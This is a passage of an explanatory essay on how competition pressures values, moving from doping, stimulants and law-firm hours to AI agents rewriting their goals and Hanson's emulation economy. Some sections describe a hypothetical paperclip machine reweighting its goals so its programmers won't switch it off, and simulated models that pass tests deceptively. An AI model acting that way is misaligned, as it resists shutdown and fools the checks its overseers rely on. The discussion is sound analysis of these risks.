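*Watching risk*, a paper on the ethics of the Enhanced Games, reports that the three clean winners avoided drugs to stay eligible for the Olympics. Olympic rules therefore governed what they did even at an event that permitted doping, with $250,000 at stake. Such rules can lose their influence, though. Armstrong said afterwards that eight members of the national swimming team, some of them world champions, had asked him how to enter the next Games (Stewart, 2026, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games, Getting Paid*). They may only have wanted the money, which he had shown they could win without drugs. The next Games may not happen, because the company lost almost $62 million in the quarter when it staged the first.

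### Longer hours and worse work

A sprinter is trying to run fast, and a stopwatch measures that directly. Most work is harder to judge, so people who compete at it may improve whatever their employer can see.

Some students and employees take prescription stimulants in the hope of working better. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested three of the most popular: methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine and modafinil. They gave 40 healthy people aged 18 to 35 a single dose of each drug and a placebo, in sessions at least a week apart, without telling them which was which. At each session the participants tackled eight knapsack problems, choosing from items that each had a weight and a value to pack as much value as possible into a bag with a weight limit. The problems are easy to understand but hard to solve, because taking the best-looking items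 first often leaves capacity that the remaining items can't fill well.

The drugs made people try harder. Participants made about seven more moves per attempt on dextroamphetamine than on the placebo, and about six more on methylphenidate. On methylphenidate they also spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were smaller and could have been due to chance. Participants found the best answer about half the time with or without drugs, but on the drugs the bags they packed were worth slightly less on average. Each move also gained them less value with all three drugs.

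People who gained more value per move than others on the placebo tended to gain less than others on the drugs, while weaker performers tended to move up, a reversal that the averages don't show. Bowman and colleagues attribute this to randomness. On the drugs, people's first full bag had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they had stopped working systematically, and that would hurt people with a good system most.

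Testing one dose on one kind of puzzle can't establish how stimulants affect people's work. *The impact of neuroscience on society*, a review of drugs that affect thinking, found that amphetamine and methylphenidate help healthy people learn, mainly when researchers test them again after a delay. The drugs may therefore help a student cramming for an exam. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, which looks at chess players, cites a pooled analysis of trials in which methylphenidate had some effect on memory but no significant effect on attention or planning. The benefits are small and depend on the task.

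Many people use such drugs anyway. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* describes a survey of about 3,000 triathletes in which an estimated 15.1% had taken something in the past year to sharpen their thinking and 13.0% had taken something to improve their bodies. It is striking that endurance athletes were at least as likely to use drugs for their minds as for their bodies, though triathletes are not typical of office workers.

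A drug that makes people work longer and slightly worse could still help their careers if employers reward long hours. In *Rat Race Redux* (1996), Renée Landers, James Rebitzer and Lowell Taylor studied American law firms, where employers seemed likely to do this. Partners in a law firm share its profits, so each of them loses money if a new partner turns out to be lazy. They can't directly see how much an associate, or junior lawyer, likes to work, so they treat long billed hours as a sign of it.

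Suppose some associates at a firm would happily work 50 hours a week for life and others 60, and the partners want to promote only the 60-hour group. If the firm expects 60 hours, some of the 50-hour group will put up with that for a few years to win a partnership. The firm may then have to expect 65 hours to deter them, so the people it wants also work longer than they like. Economists call the underlying problem adverse selection, because a firm with comfortable hours would attract the people it was trying to avoid.

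Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor surveyed associates at two large law firms and found that most would have preferred shorter hours to a pay rise. An associate who asked for shorter hours on her own would have signalled that she didn't want to work. If the firm had cut everyone's hours by 5%, the partners could still have identified the keenest associates almost as well. The long hours did produce legal work that clients paid for, so less of the effort was wasted than in the doping game. A preference on a questionnaire is weaker evidence than a choice, but the associates' answers are what the rat-race account predicts, and they would be puzzling if everyone had picked the hours that suited them.

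### How science can lose rigour without anyone cheating

Academic hiring committees may likewise lack the time to judge whether forty papers are any good, but they can count them. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) built a computer model of what happens if laboratories succeed by publishing a lot. The laboratories in the model don't cheat or respond to incentives.

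The model has 100 labs. Each time step, a lab may test a new hypothesis, and one new hypothesis in ten is true. The lab's power, W, is its chance of getting a positive result when the hypothesis is true, and in the main version every lab has a power of 0.8. Labs differ in the effort, e, that they put into rigorous methods, on a scale from 1 to 100. Effort reduces false positives, which are positive results for hypotheses that are false. Their rate is

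false-positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Effort also takes time. A lab's chance of starting a study in a given time step is 1 − 0.2 log10(e), so careful labs do fewer studies. Journals in the model accept every positive result for a new hypothesis and reject every negative one. Putting these rules together gives a lab's average output at different levels of effort:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 time steps | Share of papers that are wrong |
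|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

In a model of competing labs, the lab that puts the least effort into being careful publishes almost nine times as much as the one that puts in the most. All the labs start with an effort of 75. After each time step one lab closes, usually an old one, and a new one opens. The new lab copies the methods of whichever of ten randomly drawn labs has the most credit for its publications, with small random changes. Over a million time steps, average effort fell towards the minimum, and most published findings were false.

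Smaldino and McElreath then tested whether replication, in which one lab repeats another's study, could stop the decline in effort. They set conditions that favored it. Journals published every replication, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still collapsed. Requiring half of all studies to be replications slowed the decline, but effort eventually fell just as low.

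To find out why, they compared careful and careless labs in a simpler version where methods did not evolve. With enough replication, the careful labs did better on average, but the highest scores went to careless labs that were lucky enough to escape being checked. Since the best of ten becomes the parent, others copied these lucky careless labs. Chance can help a disadvantageous habit survive, but here it worked against rigour because only the top performers left successors, and reaching the top took both luck and carelessness.

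Some of the model's assumptions are debatable. A careless lab keeps its full power to detect true effects, so by working faster it makes more true discoveries than a careful one, about 8 per 100 time steps against 5. But it also publishes 60 false ones, and readers can't tell which are which. In real labs, sloppy work would probably miss true effects as well, which would reduce its advantage. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that real committees also give some weight to quality, and they think this may be enough to keep standards up in some fields.

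The evidence from actual journals is suggestive. Across 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011, studies had on average only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect. That figure did not improve despite decades of complaints from statisticians, which fits the idea that something keeps rewarding weak studies. But the model predicts that power should decline, and it did not. Perhaps standards had already fallen as far as journals would tolerate before anyone began to measure them.

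The race in science differs from those in sport and work because selection alone drives it, without anyone deliberately changing their methods. Scientists who copied on purpose the methods that got people hired would speed up the decline.

### What the competitors kept

These cases are good evidence that many people will harm themselves for a competitive advantage, even a small or doubtful one, but weaker evidence that everyone must do so. Many athletes at the 2011 championships stayed clean although tests rarely caught anyone, and some athletes who stayed clean in Las Vegas won.

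Human biology also limits how far such races can go. Nobody in these cases could redesign a muscle or a brain, and pushing one part harder often makes another work less well. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which electrical stimulation of one brain area helped people to learn about numbers but made it harder for them to use what they had learned automatically. Stimulating another area had the opposite effects. Software agents might face fewer trade-offs of this kind, or different ones, but we cannot tell which from these precedents.

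The people in these cases also still wanted what they had given up. Most of the overworked associates chose shorter hours when asked, because they still wanted their evenings. The scientists in the model never stopped caring about the truth, but their methods deteriorated anyway. Competition changed what people did, or whose methods spread, without changing what individuals valued. A law firm could therefore have given its associates their evenings back just by sending them home. If the associates had been able to remove their wish for free evenings, and had done so, sending them home would not have been enough.

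## Why an agent might rewrite its own goals in order to compete

An associate who could delete her wish for free evenings would have a reason to keep it, because she would still want those evenings while deciding and would expect fewer of them if she deleted the wish. An agent that values art has a similar reason to keep that value, since a successor that didn't care about art would make less of it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced system would protect its utility function, the scale on which it ranks outcomes. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that loves books until a fault, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them, and it then works against everything it had wanted.

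Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalize the argument that a rational agent will preserve its goals. The argument holds if the agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current goals. People often do neither, and *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's claim, treats them as possible counterexamples because they don't maximize utility and some deliberately avoid becoming more rational. An AI with humanlike motives might be just as careless with its goals.

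A careful agent can also compete without giving up its goal. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2019 that agents can copy a rival's methods of gaining resources and still use those resources for their own ends. This is called strategy-stealing, after a type of proof in the mathematics of games. If people controlled 99% of all resources and a hostile AI controlled 1%, the people could split into 99 groups that each copied the AI's strategy. Each group should do about as well as the AI, so people should end up with about 99% of whatever there was to win. An agent that loves art could trade, fight and save as a ruthless rival does, then turn to art once its position was secure.

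In the earlier example with plentiful resources, a group that devoted 10% to non-fitness pursuits grew by 8% per generation, but would grow by 20% if it suspended them. After fifty generations, it would be about 190 times as rich as if it had continued them. An agent that cares only about the total amount of art ever made should therefore wait. But later wealth can't restore free time to the people who went without it. And if the competition never ends, saving for one more generation may always look better than starting, in which case the agent never makes any art.

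### Threats and promises

Strategy-stealing assumes that rivals respond to what an agent does, not what it wants. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) examine what happens if others can at least partly see an agent's utility function and treat the agent accordingly.

Suppose a thief can take goods worth 10 from an agent, and that retaliating would cost the agent 15 and the thief 30. Retaliating recovers nothing, so it would turn the agent's loss of 10 into a loss of 25. An agent that cares only about its resources will let the thief go, and a thief who knows this will steal. Now suppose the agent changes its goals so that it values revenge at 20. After a theft, retaliating would leave it 5 better off by its new standards, so it would retaliate. A thief who can see this stays away, because stealing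 would leave him 20 worse off. The agent keeps its 10 and never spends the 15, so it does better even by its old standards.

The agent could not get the same result just by threatening revenge, since everyone would know it had no reason to follow through. But the change is risky, because the agent loses 25 to each thief who doesn't notice its new taste for revenge or doesn't believe in it. Without the change, it would lose 10 to every thief, so the change is worthwhile only if fewer than 40% steal anyway.

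An agent might also protect itself without changing its goals, by building a reputation for revenge or by leaving a deposit with someone who will pay for retaliation. Miller and colleagues think reputation would work less well among agents that can edit themselves. An agent that broke its word could rewrite itself to be honest and win back everyone's trust, so it would have less to lose by cheating. And if anyone can become verifiably honest, an agent that declines to do so looks suspicious. But they don't think total honesty is always best. The owner of a weak castle may need to be able to lie, because if liars are known not to exist, an attacker can infer even from the owner's silence that the castle is weak.

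Promises can change goals more deeply than threats do. In one paper's opening story, a machine wants only paperclips, and its nervous programmers are thinking of switching it off. It gives half the weight in its utility function to their wishes, because a machine half devoted to paperclips will make more of them than one that is off. Later it reduces the weight on paperclips to a third so that the rest of humanity won't fear it either. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes similar bargains under duress. A very poor system might accept payment to care about a marketer's products, and a defeated one would rather keep some of its goals than lose them all.

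Miller and colleagues argue that intense competition could push such bargains almost to the limit. If Bill gives 50% of his utility function's weight to not betraying friends and Cindy gives 51%, everyone would rather have Cindy as an ally. Suppose that many agents need scarce resources to survive, all have the same technology, none will agree to compete less, and any agent slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies. Each then has to outdo the others in trustworthiness, or in whatever else impresses them, until hardly any weight remains for paperclips.

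They expect that the weight would probably never fall to zero, because the agent would have adopted a rule against any change that reduced the expected number of paperclips. But the rule might not save the agent. If even a slight disadvantage is fatal, an agent that keeps 1% for paperclips loses to a rival that keeps nothing. The last 1% survives only if the agent can withstand a small disadvantage, or if others don't mind the agent keeping it.

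### What it costs to guard a goal

In Bostrom's safety pact, an agent lets trusted others undo its changes. This takes time that a rival could spend growing, so values may disappear from a population even though no agent decides to drop them.

Suppose two equally large groups both value art. The careful group spends 1% of its resources on checking each redesign and never loses the value. The careless group skips the checks, and each redesign accidentally causes 2% of its remaining art lovers to stop caring about art. After 100 redesigns, the careful group is 37% as large as the careless one, and 13% of the careless group still values art. Art lovers now make up about 36% of the combined population, down from 100%. After 500 redesigns, they make up less than 1%.

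The example assumes that the checks only protect art. Real checks would also catch faults that made an agent stupid or unreliable, and if those faults slowed growth by more than 1%, the careful group would grow faster. Guarding a goal is a handicap only to the extent that it requires more care than a competent designer would take anyway.

Selection can also work against agents that keep to their goals when others judge them by something else. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) describes a model in which agents divide their effort between a goal and a measurable substitute for it. Competition replaces agents that favour the goal with the offspring of agents that favour the substitute, and more intense competition replaces them faster. The agents that favour the substitute resemble the careless laboratories that published more.

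Selection can favour bad values more easily when new variants appear. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), simulated AI models face tests that some of them can pass deceptively. When beliefs mutated between generations, stronger selection reduced the models' average true value from −0.058 to −0.083 on the simulation's scale. When beliefs didn't mutate, chance and starting conditions mattered more. A combination of measures, including tests that changed as the models did, reduced deception and raised true value without lowering fitness. Selection therefore need not favour bad values, but someone has to keep improving the tests.

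### Small changes that add up

An agent that would refuse to delete its love of art might still agree to weaken it slightly. Suppose it gives art half of its resources, and can cut that share by 2% of its current value in return for 3% more total resources. It would then make about 1% more art than before, so even a devoted art lover should accept. After 100 such edits, art gets less than 7% of the agent's resources, but the agent has 19 times as many resources and makes two and a half times as much art.

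If the 3% gain came at rivals' expense and the rivals make the same edits, the gains can cancel out. Everyone then has the same resources as at the start but makes only 13% as much art. Anyone who stopped editing would have done even worse.

A sequence of edits can even turn a goal into its opposite. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance, each giving equal weight to both goals. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, by their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks that peace will bring outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The original paperclip maximizer now hates paperclips, although each change was reasonable by the goal it held at the time.

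The paperclip maximizer could have prevented this by adopting a rule that every future change must also look good by its original standard. But the thumbtack maximizer would then have less reason to trust it, because its new fondness for thumbtacks would remain subject to its old fondness for paperclips.

Motives can also shift without a deliberate edit. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how people and AI systems might come to want something for its own sake that they first wanted only as a means. This matters for strategy-stealing, because an agent that spends a long time gathering resources for art may come to care about the resources instead. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of language-model agents, found something similar when agents spent a phase on an instrumental goal before returning to their main one. They drifted further from the main goal when the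 phase was longer, and every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially. These agents were following instructions, though, and did not rewrite their own motives.

Some goals may also withstand pressure better than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), agents readily broke instructions that conflicted with security or privacy but mostly resisted giving up those values, although one of the three models traded privacy for usefulness. It is unclear how much goal drift competition alone would produce. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), researchers don't yet know whether agents that repeatedly keep their most useful updates become less safe when nobody is attacking them.

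### Mistakes about one's own goals

The goal-preservation argument of Everitt and colleagues assumes a perfect optimizer. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) relaxes that assumption in two ways. An agent that lacks knowledge may make bad bets, but its ignorance doesn't lead to misaligned successors. But an agent that optimizes imperfectly may choose a successor whose goals are slightly wrong, and the error can grow exponentially as each successor chooses the next. If an agent began 1% off target and each redesign made the error a tenth larger, it would be 97% off after 48 redesigns.

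Competition makes an agent more likely to edit its goals in ways that are mistakes by its own standards, because reflection takes time. An agent that stopped to ask what it loved about art might discover that it cared about the audience's pleasure, and so refuse an edit that kept the paintings but removed that pleasure. A rival with the same values that never asked would mistakenly accept the edit, but it might still win.

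### Races that agreement can end, and locusts

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can survive competition. He distinguished labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith expects machines to outcompete people at almost all work eventually. Human values could still compete if machines acted on them, so he supposes that engineers have learned to give machines the right goals and asks whether those goals would be a handicap.

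Some competition, like the doping game, leaves everyone worse off by their own standards. Two powers racing to colonize the universe might burn most of what they found to travel faster, although both would rather go slowly. Arms races work the same way. Carlsmith is optimistic that coordination can prevent many of these races. He thinks *Meditations on Moloch* doesn't distinguish them clearly enough from cases where strategy-stealing fails, and agreement may not fix those cases.

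His main example is an agent with "locust" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. When it reaches a galaxy, it might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% sooner. An art lover cannot do the same, because it would have no galaxy left to fill with art. A paperclip maximizer has the same problem, so it and the art lover could agree not to burn galaxies. The locust would refuse, because the agreement would take away the only thing it wants. The locust would also enjoy an arms race that its rivals regarded as a waste.

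Carlsmith lists other ways in which good values might hold an agent back. The agent might refuse to lie, cheat or steal. The most effective methods might involve suffering or tyranny, which would defeat the purpose of winning. The agent might have to protect something fragile, such as biological human beings, and its values might be harder to spread by persuasion. It would also need resources to keep its values from drifting, and time to reflect.

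An audience member objected that bad agents could have many of these handicaps too. Carlsmith agreed, and conceded that it was slightly unfair to pick the worst possible rival from every conceivable set of values, since real competition might never produce one. Another audience member pointed out that no locusts exist yet. Carlsmith replied that competition could still favour each step towards them, because an agent that starts to want power for its own sake may gain a slight edge.

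If strategy-stealing fails, the usual remedy is to restrict competition. Governments might forbid anyone to create agents with locust values, or limit how fast agents reproduce, settle space, develop technology or build weapons. Carlsmith finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. The controllers would need enormous foresight. They would have to watch for conflict within their own system and drift in their own values, without stopping all growth and learning. A failed attempt might bring tyranny or stagnation, so he compares unrestricted competition with the controls people would probably get as well as the ones they would like. He still concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of restriction, at least on locusts. He is less sure that a locust world would be worthless, since its inhabitants would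 need the intelligence to build spaceships and might well be conscious.

### Whether locusts would gain much

The danger from locusts depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier in space. One reader of the talk put the chance that defence is easier at about 80%, and estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. Distances in space are so great that an attacker would need far more resources than a defender. Whoever reached a galaxy first could protect it with a small part of its resources and use the rest for art, and locusts could not take it however fast they grew.

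The same reader acknowledged some weaknesses in this argument. The most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge an attack, and somebody might be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. Another reader added that strong defences would protect cruel civilizations as well as kind ones.

Defence also doesn't determine who gets the unclaimed galaxies. If a locust and an art lover leave the same place together in the same direction, and the locust is 1% faster, it reaches every galaxy first. If they start far apart and spread through separate regions, the locust claims only about 3% more space in the same time, because volume grows with the cube of distance. If everyone already travels close to the speed of light, burning a galaxy adds very little speed. Locusts are therefore most dangerous where they share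 a frontier with others and can still gain speed by burning galaxies.

### When competition changes ends

Competition can change an agent's methods whenever a better one is available, but it puts pressure on the agent's goals only if they affect how well it competes. A love of art doesn't put an agent at a disadvantage if the agent can postpone pursuing it without losing anything and nobody else can see it. It becomes a handicap if allies want proof that the agent is devoted to something else, if protecting it takes resources, or if it rules out a winning method.

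How much such a handicap matters depends on how much surplus the agent has. The gradual loss of values through selection is harder to prevent than the bargains Miller and colleagues describe, because even an agent far-sighted enough to refuse a bad bargain cannot stop its careless rivals from multiplying.

Visible goals can also help agents defend their values together. If they all agreed to keep at least half their weight on their original values, each could check that the others had complied. Miller and colleagues think this would make the agreement more stable, although an agent might still cheat by making a change that only one neighbour could see.

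## Emulation economies and lives of constant work

Rivals that don't guard their values are more dangerous if they multiply quickly, and few things could multiply faster than software workers. Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that if firms could cheaply run emulations of human brains, or ems, most ems would earn little more than the cost of their computers and would work for most of their waking lives. Economists call this kind of competition, in which numbers grow until the typical competitor earns only enough to survive, Malthusian. The name comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued around 1800 that population growth tends to push labourers' wages back down.

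### How copying lowers pay

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes a hypothetical contract lawyer who is already an emulation. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy will have to start from scratch. The lawyer is indifferent to having more people like herself around, so she agrees if she expects the copy to find life worth living. If contract lawyers are well paid, the copy may find life worth living even if she has to borrow the money for her own computer and repay it from her wages.

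The copy needs no childhood or law school, because she remembers the original's. She can start work at once, and then somebody can make her the same offer. She and her copies will keep accepting as long as contract lawyers earn more than the minimum she would work for. Other ems may refuse to copy themselves, but that does little to keep wages up, since copies of one willing lawyer can fill every vacancy. Pay falls to about the lowest amount that any competent em willing to be copied will accept, and lawyers who demand more lose their work to her copies.

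Suppose an em lawyer's pay starts at 100 times the cost of running it, the number of copies doubles every day, and pay falls in proportion to their number. Pay then halves every day and reaches the running cost after log2(100) = 6.6 days, when there are 100 times as many lawyers. If pay started at 10,000 times the running cost, this would take 13 days. If it started at 100 times but demand for lawyers doubled every month, the fall would take about five and a half hours longer than with constant demand.

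Daily doubling is the unrealistic part, because each copy needs a computer that somebody has to build. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that an em economy would double every few weeks, based partly on how long factories take to produce their own weight in goods. If copies doubled every month, pay would take six to seven months to fall to the running cost. But a shortage of computers would not keep the workers rich. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that people would keep making copies until they had bid up the price of computing to match the falling wages. If there were only enough computers for ten times the original number of lawyers, pay would fall to ten times the old running cost and the rent on a computer would rise to the same level, so the lawyers would be at subsistence and the owners of the computers would collect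 the difference.

In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson divided an em's wage into the cost of running the em, its share of the cost of training, and any extra pay needed to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If training costs as much as running an em for 20 years, and 10,000 copies split that cost, each copy's share equals the cost of running it for about 18 hours. The extra pay matters more, because an em with a unique skill could hold out for a high price until a second em learned to do the same job. Hanson expects such premiums to have mostly disappeared by the time 1,000 people have become ems and engineers have found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds. Almost all wages would then be at most about four times the running cost.

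### The present as an exception

People today could have many more descendants than they do. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted as many as possible would donate sperm as often as he could, and a woman would donate eggs. Few people do either, because people evolved a desire for sex and an urge to look after children, but not much desire for descendants in the abstract. Bostrom calls the present an evolutionary disequilibrium because inherited desires no longer fit the conditions in which people live, and selection has not had time to adjust them.

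Bostrom attributes two centuries of rising incomes to two limits on population growth. People want few children, and each child takes years to produce and raise. The first limit could disappear even without new technology. He cites a 1953 study of the Hutterites, a religious community opposed to birth control, in which the average woman had nine children. If every child survived, stayed in the community and did the same, each generation would be 4.5 times as large as the last, and 10,000 people would become eight billion in about nine generations. The second limit would not apply to ems, because a copy is an adult from the start.

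Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, dancing, conversation and sport among the things people do for their own sake. The inclination to do them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but he sees no good reason to be confident that it will keep helping. In a scenario he calls All-Work-And-No-Fun, the fittest way of life is endless repetitive labour aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. He supposes that the workers remain conscious, but thinks such a world would still have lost most of what makes life good. He treats separately the danger that minds might outsource their thinking until nobody conscious was left.

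Art might survive as a way to show off, as the peacock's tail has. Bostrom doubts we can count on this. Much natural display serves to attract mates, which ems don't need in order to reproduce, and an auditor could check an em's abilities more efficiently than an audience could, just as lenders now look at bank statements rather than designer suits. Some displays would also be no great loss, such as the Kwakiutl chiefs on the north-west coast of America destroying vast amounts of their own wealth to outdo one another. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, asked why men don't already court women with an accountant's certificate. One reply was that the first man to try it would look strange. More efficient signals may therefore take a long time to replace songs and jokes, though an employer choosing which em to copy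 would have less reason to care about looking strange.

Bostrom's eudaemonic agents, who keep such enjoyments, could lose to harder workers by dying out or by holding an ever smaller share of the world. An em who lives on wages and insists on free afternoons may be unable to pay for her computer once wages have fallen to the cost of running it. An em who lives on savings can last much longer. Suppose art lovers start with half of all wealth, which grows by 5% a month after they have paid for their concerts, while their rivals' half grows by 10%. After five years the art lovers are almost 19 times as rich as they were, but their share has fallen to about 6%. Bostrom also regards a shrinking share as a disaster, but he allows that rivals who increase total wealth could leave the art lovers better off.

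Bostrom's remedy for both outcomes is a singleton, which could be a world government, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that people enforced. Because it would have no outside rivals to fall behind, it could tax minds built only for work, subsidize those that kept their enjoyments, and ban the most dangerous types of agent. He doesn't trust the market to preserve eudaemonic life, because a million people might all want it to continue while each left the others to pay for it. He grants that a singleton could become permanently oppressive, and he doesn't claim to know that competition will lead to a bad outcome without one.

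### A day's work in Hanson's economy

In Hanson's more detailed account of life in such an economy, most wages would go to copies of about 1,000 people, whom he expects to be as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. The copies of each person form a clan. Employers would choose people who were clever, persistent, conscientious, agreeable and calm. He also expects most ems to be married, religious and at their best in the morning, because people like that tend to be more productive.

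A typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed, so her subjective day would last less than a minute and a half on an ordinary clock. She might work for 12 hours of that day and sleep for eight, leaving four hours that she could spend in beautiful, comfortable virtual surroundings. She need never be hungry, ill, dirty or in pain. Sex would be optional, and some ems might suppress the desire for it. She would show off less than people do now, partly because she would be poorer and partly because others would already know her clan well.

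Some leisure survives in Hanson's scenario even though incomes are close to subsistence, mainly because he assumes that the brain is too complex for anyone to reorganize. Engineers can make small adjustments to an em but can't remove her need for rest. Ems work long hours because employers copy people who already like to work, without having to edit anyone's motives. In terms of the Price equation, nearly all of the change comes from selection, which takes months instead of the centuries it would take over human generations.

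Employers could avoid the need for rest by using short-lived copies, which Hanson calls spurs. An employer copies an em at the start of her working day, when she is fresh, and the copy does a task and then ends or retires. An em who works 12 hours in every 24 needs a computer for all 24, but a spur needs one only while she works. Hanson estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, and he expects them to do most of the work. Most spurs would never have an evening off, though the original could. Employers would lose whatever the spurs had learned, so jobs that depend on experience would still need longer-lived ems.

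Hanson thinks that even a long-lived em would become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience. It could then retire and run more slowly. Running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so a year of experience costs about the same at any speed, but a slower em's savings have more time to grow during that year. If savings doubled every month, roughly in line with the economy, a retired em running at human speed could live on the interest from savings equal to one month's running costs for as long as that growth lasted. At 1,000 times human speed, it would need 1,000 times as much. Modest savings could therefore fund a long, idle retirement, although a war or a collapse of em civilization could end it early.

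### Copies that accept deletion

An em who minds being deleted will want to keep running after its job is over, so it costs more to employ than one who doesn't mind. Shulman argues that competition would therefore favour "superorganisms", groups of related ems who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

People's productivity varies a lot with tiredness, boredom and distraction. A superorganism could save a copy of a worker at her best, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times over for jobs that take less than an hour. It could also try thousands of ways to educate copies of the same em, keep the best result and delete the rest. If wages were already at subsistence, even a modest gain would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers.

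Shulman thinks that some people already hold views that would make them willing to accept deletion. In a survey of philosophers that he cites, more than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that a person would survive if a machine destroyed her body and built an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she would die. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death, particularly if another copy could continue their projects. An emulation who cared only about her own future copies would still have a reason to train them to care about one another.

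The advantage could extend to war. Shulman imagines a power that can destroy another by striking first, but will lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would see that loss as a catastrophe, but a superorganism might regard it as a routine round of deletions, since it could replace the dead as soon as it had built new computers. Most threats would therefore not deter it.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that ordinary contracts and property rights could bring most of the same gains. An em could agree before her creation that her life would end when she could no longer pay for it. He points out that farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't yield enough, and they didn't need to share their neighbours' values. He also thinks a group that kept returning to one saved mind would learn slowly, because it might be unable to combine what different copies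 had learned in different jobs. The parts of an organism and the members of a small team often share values closely, but the members of a species or nation rarely do, and Hanson sees little reason to expect ems to do so across a whole civilization.

Hanson's objection is a good argument against very large superorganisms, but his own contracts would also favour ems who don't cling to life. He concedes there would be some selection for people who accept such terms peacefully, so he and Shulman mainly disagree about how strong it would be. In either economy, wanting to see tomorrow for its own sake would be a non-fitness value, and it would put a worker whose job lasts an hour at a serious disadvantage.

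### Whether such lives would be good

Hanson's book concludes that most ems would think it good to be an em. This is plausible, but it may not reassure someone who shares Bostrom's concern. Employers would prefer to copy people who were happy with the terms, so most ems would probably be satisfied whether or not they had lost anything valuable. Their satisfaction would still count in favour of their lives. Whether hard work would be pleasant for the minds that do it best is a separate question.

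In comments on *Superintelligence 18*, another session of the same reading group, Hanson objected to comparing ems with slaves. He wrote that most people who have ever lived were poor but did not live like slaves, and that ems would be free of the hunger and sickness that made poverty so hard. Another commenter replied that ems who cared about pleasant surroundings would lose out to ems who ignored them and concentrated on work. Hanson answered that surroundings could be luxurious without being distracting. He may be right about a beautiful view, which would add little to an em's costs. Free time is harder to defend because an hour of it uses as much computing as an hour of work.

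The disagreement depends partly on how we count lives. In the lawyer example, copying turns one well-paid lawyer into 100 who each earn a hundredth as much. If the rich life is worth 50 and each poor life is worth 1, the copies' lives are worth 100 in total, twice as much as before, although the average has fallen by 98%. If each poor life were worth only 0.3, the total would fall too. Hanson gives a lot of weight to the extra people. When a commenter proposed abundance for everyone, he replied that this would require strict population limits, which would mean abundance for those who already existed and the worst possible poverty for those who did not yet exist. Many people would answer that somebody who never exists isn't deprived of anything.

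Hanson also asks his readers not to condemn their descendants too quickly. Foragers criticized farming life, and farmers criticized industrial life. He says a parent thinking of disowning a child should first look closely at how the child lives and check that they disagree about a core value, not just an opinion the parent could revise. He accepts that somebody could do this carefully and still reject the em world. This is sensible advice about unfamiliar customs, but Bostrom worries about things such as friendship and play, which people would find harder to give up as mere opinions.

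In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson applies the criticism to the present. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, which seems impossible with the roughly 10^70 atoms in the galaxy. He therefore expects growth to slow and populations to catch up, unless strong central controls prevent it. Most of our distant descendants would then live near subsistence, though he expects them to be basically happy. They would remember our era as a "dreamtime", when people were rich enough to act on false beliefs and unadaptive values without suffering much for it. His examples include small families, medicine that doesn't improve health, and schooling that doesn't make people more productive.

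Hanson calls these habits "unadaptive" only in the sense that they don't help the people who have them to spread, which is no reason to think them bad. A couple who have two children and a garden are not making a mistake unless they wanted more descendants. His argument is stronger for people who pay for medicine to get well when it does not make them healthier, because they fail by their own standards.

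Fifteen years later, Hanson thought that his essay had concentrated too much on delusions. He had noticed that selection between cultures had weakened, but had overlooked how much faster each culture was changing from within. He also had not considered how the effects might build up during the dream time, or how hard and painful it might be to return to adaptive behaviour. These omissions matter for anyone who hopes that slack will preserve what people value now, because when selection is weak, a culture's values may drift a long way even without pressure from competitors.

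### What the forecast depends on

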